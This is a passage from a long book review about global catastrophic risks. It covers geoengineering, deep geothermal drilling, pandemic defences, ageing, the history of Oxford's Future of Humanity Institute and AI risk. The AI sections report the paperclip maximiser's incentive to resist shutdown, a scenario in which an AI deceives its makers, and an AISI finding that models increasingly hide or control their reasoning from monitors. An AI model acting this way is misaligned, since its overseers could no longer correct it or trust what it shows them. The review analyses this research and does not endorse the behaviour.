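The company estimates that a gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Someone who emits five tonnes a year would need five grams in the first year. But the droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In the second year the same person would need ten grams to cover both years' emissions, and after 40 years they would need 200 grams a year. The method appeals because even that is a small amount. But if everybody relied on it and then stopped, the postponed warming would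 arrive within years.

Environmentalists object that aerosol injection doesn't address the causes of warming or related problems such as air pollution. They also warn that it could alter weather patterns and, at worst, cause acid rain. Many other people feel that nobody should tamper with the planet. Ough answers them by quoting Anders Sandberg on the climate, "If you break it, you bought it," and by arguing that burning fossil fuels for decades was already a kind of geoengineering.

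That answers the complaint about tampering better than the complaint about causes. Ough's answer on causes is mostly a prediction that some governments will probably attempt serious solar geoengineering within a few years, "for better or worse", because cutting emissions is proving so painful. He may be right, but a cheap way to hide the warming could make voters even less willing to pay for cuts.

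Consent is an even harder problem. Ough concedes that geoengineering will probably go ahead without the agreement of everyone it affects, though he says people should not lightly break the taboo against that. The company Make Sunsets has already released balloons in Mexico without asking the government, which responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban. Ough also worries about public paranoia. After the deadly Texas floods of July 2025, conspiracy theorists who blamed deliberate interference vandalised weather-monitoring equipment.

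Milne calls aerosol injection a "nightmare" and accuses Ough of supporting it, but the essay is more ambivalent. It calls aerosol injection a "dark art" and geoengineering a Pandora's box, though Ough is plainly more impatient with the environmentalists than with the "climate cowboys". The US government has funded research into solar geoengineering, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has its own programme. According to Ough, the US Environmental Protection Agency had indicated by July 2025 that it would shut Make Sunsets down if the company grew much bigger.

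### Geothermal power and the deepest holes

Geothermal power raises fewer moral problems. Poole liked this chapter best, but joked that the cheap energy would go to more AI data centres. Ough said he was amazed that another reviewer did not find the subject "ravishingly exciting".

Most geothermal power stations are in places such as Iceland, where hot water lies near the surface. Deeper drilling would make the same heat available almost anywhere. The chapter's title, "Supercritical", refers to water above about 374°C and 220 times normal atmospheric pressure, which is neither an ordinary liquid nor an ordinary gas. It carries far more usable energy than the cooler water in most geothermal wells, so a well that reached it could produce several times as much power.

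The obstacle is reaching rock that hot. The world's deepest hole, the Kola Superdeep Borehole in Russia's far north-west, took Soviet drillers nearly 20 years to drill to 12 kilometres. The rock there reached about 180°C, much hotter than they had expected, and became too soft to drill properly. Mechanical bits also wear out in hard rock, and crews must haul up kilometres of pipe to replace one.

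The American company Quaise wants to drill the deepest part of the hole without a bit. It uses millimetre waves, which are very high-frequency radio waves, rather than the "transparent lasers" Ough mentions in his short description of the chapter. A gyrotron, a device that fusion researchers developed to heat plasma, generates the waves on the surface. A metal pipe guides them down the hole, where they melt and vaporise the rock, and a flow of gas carries the debris away. Millimetre waves have a longer wavelength than laser light, so they can pass through dust that would scatter a laser beam.

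Quaise's approach combines fusion and drilling expertise, which is why Ough interviews both a founder who used to work in oil and gas and a former fusion scientist. In 2025 Quaise drilled about 100 metres into granite in Texas. It has talked of going as deep as 20 kilometres, where keeping the beam strong and the hole open will be much harder. Ough also covers less exotic projects, including a US government field laboratory and a site in Cornwall. Geothermal companies elsewhere are already adapting the oil industry's techniques for drilling sideways and fracturing rock, and these may well produce useful amounts of power before Quaise does.

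### Pandemics and biological weapons

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's placeholder name for a future epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. In the chapter of that name, Ough imagines an engineered pathogen escaping from a laboratory and causing a pandemic worse than Covid-19.

He is especially interested in defences that would work against almost any germ, such as far-UVC lamps, which, unlike vaccines, do not have to be designed for a particular germ. They produce ultraviolet light at around 222 nanometres, which damages viruses and bacteria in the air but barely gets through the dead outer layer of human skin. Older germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength that can burn skin and eyes, so people must stay out of the beam. In principle, far-UVC lamps could clean the air of a crowded classroom during a lesson. They also produce some ozone, so ventilation is important,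 and researchers do not yet know how many infections the lamps would prevent in real buildings.

Self-sterilising surfaces apply the same idea to door handles and handrails. Copper, for example, kills many microbes on contact. Such surfaces would help less against a disease that spreads mainly through the air, as Covid-19 did.

Chapter 10 is about people who turned diseases into weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since the 1970s but, unlike New START, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

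In a separate interview for Prospect, Ough and Jaime Yassif, who oversaw work on global health security at NTI's biosecurity programme, discussed two ways to close such gaps. One is the Joint Assessment Mechanism, under which UN-backed experts would investigate where an outbreak came from. If governments expected an investigation, they might take more care with their laboratories and be less tempted to cheat. The mechanism could still struggle in a case like Sverdlovsk, because investigators would need access that a guilty government would have strong reason to refuse.

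Yassif also wants companies that sell made-to-order DNA to scientists to have software that can cheaply check both the customer and the order. If the checks were expensive, a careful company could lose business to a careless one. Ough's joke example is a Mr Kim who wants smallpox DNA sent to Pyongyang. But according to Poole, Ough argues in the book that the danger of biological warfare is greater than ever, partly because of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench. Their owners do not have to order DNA from a supplier, so the checks would also have to cover the machines and the people who buy them.

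Yassif told Ough that the next pandemic could be as bad as Covid-19 or "orders of magnitude worse". When a member of Congress asked her whether the United States was prepared, she answered "No." She found people more willing to listen after Covid-19, but her proposals need many countries to act together. A school or an office, by contrast, could install far-UVC lamps on its own.

### Ageing

Ough's last chapter, "The Methuselarity", is named after a term coined by the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. It combines Methuselah, who lived to 969 in the Bible, with the "singularity", a supposed point at which technological progress becomes explosive. De Grey uses it for the point when treatments for ageing start to improve faster than people age. A treatment would not have to be a complete cure. If it gave a 60-year-old another 20 healthy years, researchers would have those 20 years to find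 the next treatment, and so on. The weakness of the idea is that each new treatment would have to repair kinds of damage that no doctor had seen before, in people older than anyone had ever been.

Ageing contributes to most of the world's deaths, so it kills more people in an ordinary year than almost any disaster in history. But it fits awkwardly in a book about global catastrophe, because births more than replace the dead and a cure would not protect humanity from an asteroid.

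A cure would, however, give people a better reason to worry about such disasters, because the dangers they now leave to their descendants would be more likely to happen in their own lifetimes. At the ice-core rate of one magnitude 7 eruption every 625 years, a person who lived for 1,000 years would have about an 80% chance of experiencing at least one.

A Goodreads reader who enjoyed the chapter noted that it covers ways to extend the longest lives but not how much decent health care and the control of diseases such as malaria could raise life expectancy in poorer countries. The omission is odd in a book so closely connected to effective altruism, a movement that started with those problems.

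## The Future of Humanity Institute and the AI chapters

Chapter 8, "The Misfit Prodigy", is a history of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and his colleagues developed much of the modern case for worrying about AI. It opens with the institute's closure, then goes back to explain why Oxford University shut down such an influential group.

### How FHI began

Bostrom had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He belonged to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and extend lifespans. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, and by 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. He knew James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist who lived on his own island in Bermuda, and learned that Martin planned to fund research about the future. FHI staff liked to tell a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin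 at a donors' dinner and won him over. Ough treats this as lore, since Martin is dead and Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when.

In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. FHI got very little of it. Its initial funding from Martin was £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

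Bostrom wanted clever people to work on questions with no established methods. Anders Sandberg was a computational neuroscientist who also impressed his interviewers by knowing how to design websites. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. Eric Drexler was an engineer famous for his ideas about nanotechnology, which means building machines on the scale of molecules. Ough distinguishes them by how they thought. Bostrom sorted vague ideas into categories, Ord put numbers on them, and Drexler started with a blueprint. None of them had to teach, and Bostrom compared his staff to jewels that needed a setting made for them.

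The early work was mostly about the ethics of enhancing human abilities, partly because the European Union would pay for it. Sandberg writes that by about 2010, enhancement looked less important than global catastrophes and AI.

### The turn to AI

Bostrom began a book on existential risks in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI better than humans at most intellectual work might improve its own design, and that each improvement could make the next one easier. He also argued that greater intelligence would not by itself give the system humane goals.

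His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI told to increase a factory's paperclip output. If it can improve itself, it ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off, so a powerful system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to seize resources and resist being switched off, even if nobody made it malicious.

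Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Musk gave FHI money. Sam Altman, who then ran a Silicon Valley start-up programme, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI.

FHI's researchers also did practical work. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. According to Ough, every major language model now relies on it. Owain Evans and two younger scholars made a widely used test of whether models give true answers. Katja Grace, with Evans and others, started the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' views on where AI is heading.

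Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted FHI £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says the donation behind the grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had received up to then. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff and had run out of room for desks.

### "Killed by paperwork"

In 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent, and researchers whose contracts ran out left without being replaced.

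Ough finds fault with both the university and FHI. FHI's staff once exchanged 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after the donor and the university had both approved it. A team forecasting the spread of Covid-19 had to abandon an expansion because the university could not easily accept money to pay outside programmers. FHI's staff, for their part, used the wrong email service and travelled without risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the magazine article that Ough expanded into this chapter, reports that the faculty ended up paying the monthly bills for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. FHI and the university also disagreed more deeply about what counted as good work. Oxford philosophers advanced by publishing in prestigious journals, while FHI prized ideas that might change the world.

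Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, which he showed Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated poorly, communicated too little with his staff, and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

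In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to release it. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the bluntness of the sentence, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear it. He apologised and called the email disgusting. Some of FHI's staff disliked the apology, in which he said that the question of genetic differences between groups was outside his expertise. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

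Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, heard the news in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

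The weakness of this part of the chapter is that its suggestions of jealousy and personal grudges come mostly from people on FHI's side, because the head of the faculty declined to comment and Oxford repeated a vague statement. Two facts suggest that FHI bore a good share of the blame. Another unconventional research group, the Global Priorities Institute, still existed in the same faculty when Ough wrote, and Sandberg, who had reason to be loyal, lists neglect of university politics among FHI's failures.

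### FHI's record

Ough credits Bostrom's team with making a persuasive case for AI safety and turning existential risk into a serious academic subject. He thinks the world would have started governing AI without FHI, but later and with fewer experts. Plenty of evidence supports this. FHI's administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up a similar centre at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation.

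Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's research was poor and perhaps even harmful. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. Ough illustrates this with factory farming. Its profits go to a few companies while the risk of a new animal disease falls on everyone, so the farms keep spreading and researchers work on better masks. FHI usually replied that a small institute could do little about causes on that scale. Cremer's criticism also applies to Ough's book, which gives most hazards a chapter each and focuses more on defences against them than on their causes.

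Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on global catastrophic risks, doubts the paperclip story. He told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over, but he said the technology might change direction and make Bostrom's ideas "seem correct again". It has partly changed direction, as companies now use AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. But many systems still compete, as Baum expected.

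FHI may have helped to cause the danger it warned about. Ough suggests that Altman and other company bosses might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Altman co-founded OpenAI, with Musk among others, the year after *Superintelligence* came out. But Demis Hassabis had already founded the AI company DeepMind when he spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, so at least one of the main competitors was founded before the book came out. Bostrom himself says it is too early to tell whether FHI did good or harm.

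### Looking inside the machine

Ough interviews Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda about mechanistic interpretability for Chapter 11, which covers AI alignment (making AI pursue its makers' aims). A language model is an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to use those numbers to work out what the model is computing. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* introduces Nanda's account of the work as an attempt to be "the biology of AI".

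*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, showed what success would look like. The researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, then examined how it did so. The network had learned to represent each number as a position on a circle and to add by rotating. When the researchers removed the parts of its calculation that did this, its answers went wrong, which confirmed that they had found the method it used.

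Large models are much harder to read because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey helped develop a partial remedy called sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the model's activity using a far longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match recognisable ideas. If one reliably marked deception, developers could watch for it.

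That hope has weakened. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave work on the autoencoders a lower priority. The chapter then turns to Buck Shlegeris, who left interpretability for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

### Downing Street, and a comparison with the bomb

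The title of Chapter 12, "Poking the Shoggoth", comes from a joke among AI researchers that a chatbot is a shoggoth wearing a smiling mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The poking refers to testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, checking among other things whether they could help with hacking or with making chemical and biological weapons.

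Ough tells the story partly through insiders at 10 Downing Street, and he admires the result. He has named AISI among several recent British government successes that he thinks worked because they sat outside the normal bureaucracy. His account of FHI suggests why that would appeal to him.

Poole is more suspicious. He notes that the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name when it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, and presumes that the company disliked the implication that AI might be unsafe. This is an odd guess, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often talks about the danger. The newsletter article *On AI Doom* quotes him as giving a 25% chance of a "really, really bad outcome".

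Ough had already raised governance in Chapter 4, where he compares the development of nuclear weapons with that of AI. The physics behind the bomb began as cheap laboratory science, much as AI did, and governments had to decide how to control it while racing their rivals. But the inspectors who enforced the New START treaty could count missiles, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Private companies also make the best models, and hundreds of millions of people want to use them every day.

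Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes the comparison further than Ough is known to. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argues that humanity has been lucky with nuclear weapons and can't count on the same luck with AI that nobody controls. He thinks all governments should be able to agree to ban superintelligence, since none would benefit from a technology that took away its power. But each government may believe its own companies could control such a system, even if its rivals' companies could not. A ban would also need a way to check compliance, and the treaty that had one has expired.

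### Daniel Kokotajlo and AI 2027

In Chapter 13, on whistleblowers, Ough interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares.

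Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional American company builds AI that can do AI research, so each generation of systems helps build the next one faster. The company's researchers find signs that their best system is deceiving them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company presses on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can understand. Humanity survives, though a small committee holds enormous power.

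El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, groups the scenario with another book and attributes to both the claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overlooks the scenario's second ending. He traces the argument to Bostrom and the mathematician I. J. Good, and usefully divides it into three steps: AI starts to improve itself rapidly, it becomes superintelligent, and its goals turn out to be lethally different from ours. A reader can accept the first step, or the first two, and still reject the third.

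### Does AI deserve so many chapters?

Poole thinks the book has too many chapters on what he calls AI doomers. Chapters 11 to 13 and much of Chapter 8 are about AI, and together they make up about a quarter of the book. Whether that is too much depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and Poole has little patience with attempts to estimate that likelihood.

People in the field often ask each other for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Poole compares this to "blindfold darts" because nobody agrees on how to calculate the figure. He has a point. *On AI Doom* lists Amodei's 25% alongside Musk's 20% and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, but Musk's figure is for human extinction and Amodei's is for something vaguer. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10% depending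 on how the question was worded.

However, not knowing p(doom) is no more reason to assume that it is low than that it is high. Poole himself calls supervolcanoes and asteroids "much more dangerous in the real world" than AI, a comparison that requires some estimate of the danger from AI. Geologists can count past eruptions, but there are no past superintelligences, which is a good reason to distrust any precise p(doom).

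Poole also suspects that AI doomerism is "just another millennarian apocalypse cult". The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, has published a similar reading, in which doom scenarios follow the pattern of religious prophecy, moving from a corrupt world to a warning, a time of trials and a final crisis. Some details in Ough's portrait of FHI fit this reading, such as a revered leader and hopes of defeating death. But a warning that fits the pattern may be true or false. The council's own example of the final crisis includes an approaching asteroid, a danger Poole takes seriously. The worry also isn't confined to a sect. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind such fears, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed a public warning about extinction from AI.

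His remaining complaint is that nobody in the book seems bothered by the harm AI already does, such as inventing legal cases, weakening students' ability to think and taking work from artists. This is too sweeping, since Evans's test of truthfulness in Chapter 8 concerns a fault closely related to the invented cases. Ough himself has said that even if AI never threatens human survival, it might create a world that people would not have chosen. He gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see online, which he calls extractive. He would like more work on AI that helps people lead fulfilling lives, though he admits he has no idea what such AI would look like. But he said this after the book came out, so it is better evidence of his own views than of the balance of his chapters.

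Poole wrote in August 2025 that no one knew how to build a superintelligence and that everyone was relying on their impressions of the latest chatbot. There is better evidence now. In May 2026 his magazine published *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, which cited an Anthropic model that could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system without human help.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has meanwhile brought its forecasts forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The second-quarter update brought the group's dates only slightly closer, but its forecasters felt somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. Fully automated coding would make the first of El Louadi's steps more likely, and perhaps the second, but it would not be direct evidence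 for the third. The dates are also forecasts by people who were already worried.

AISI's latest work is closer to the third step. Developers often monitor an AI system by having another one read the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and that they have become better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In the technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state that alignment is not solved and that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

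None of this shows that an AI system would try to kill everyone, or that it would succeed. The tests took place under artificial conditions, and a model that can hide its reasoning when asked may have nothing to hide. But if a future system did have dangerous goals, its developers would now be less likely to notice in time. People can still honestly hold very different p(doom)s, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with the headline on Poole's review, which called the AI apocalypse "the least of our worries".
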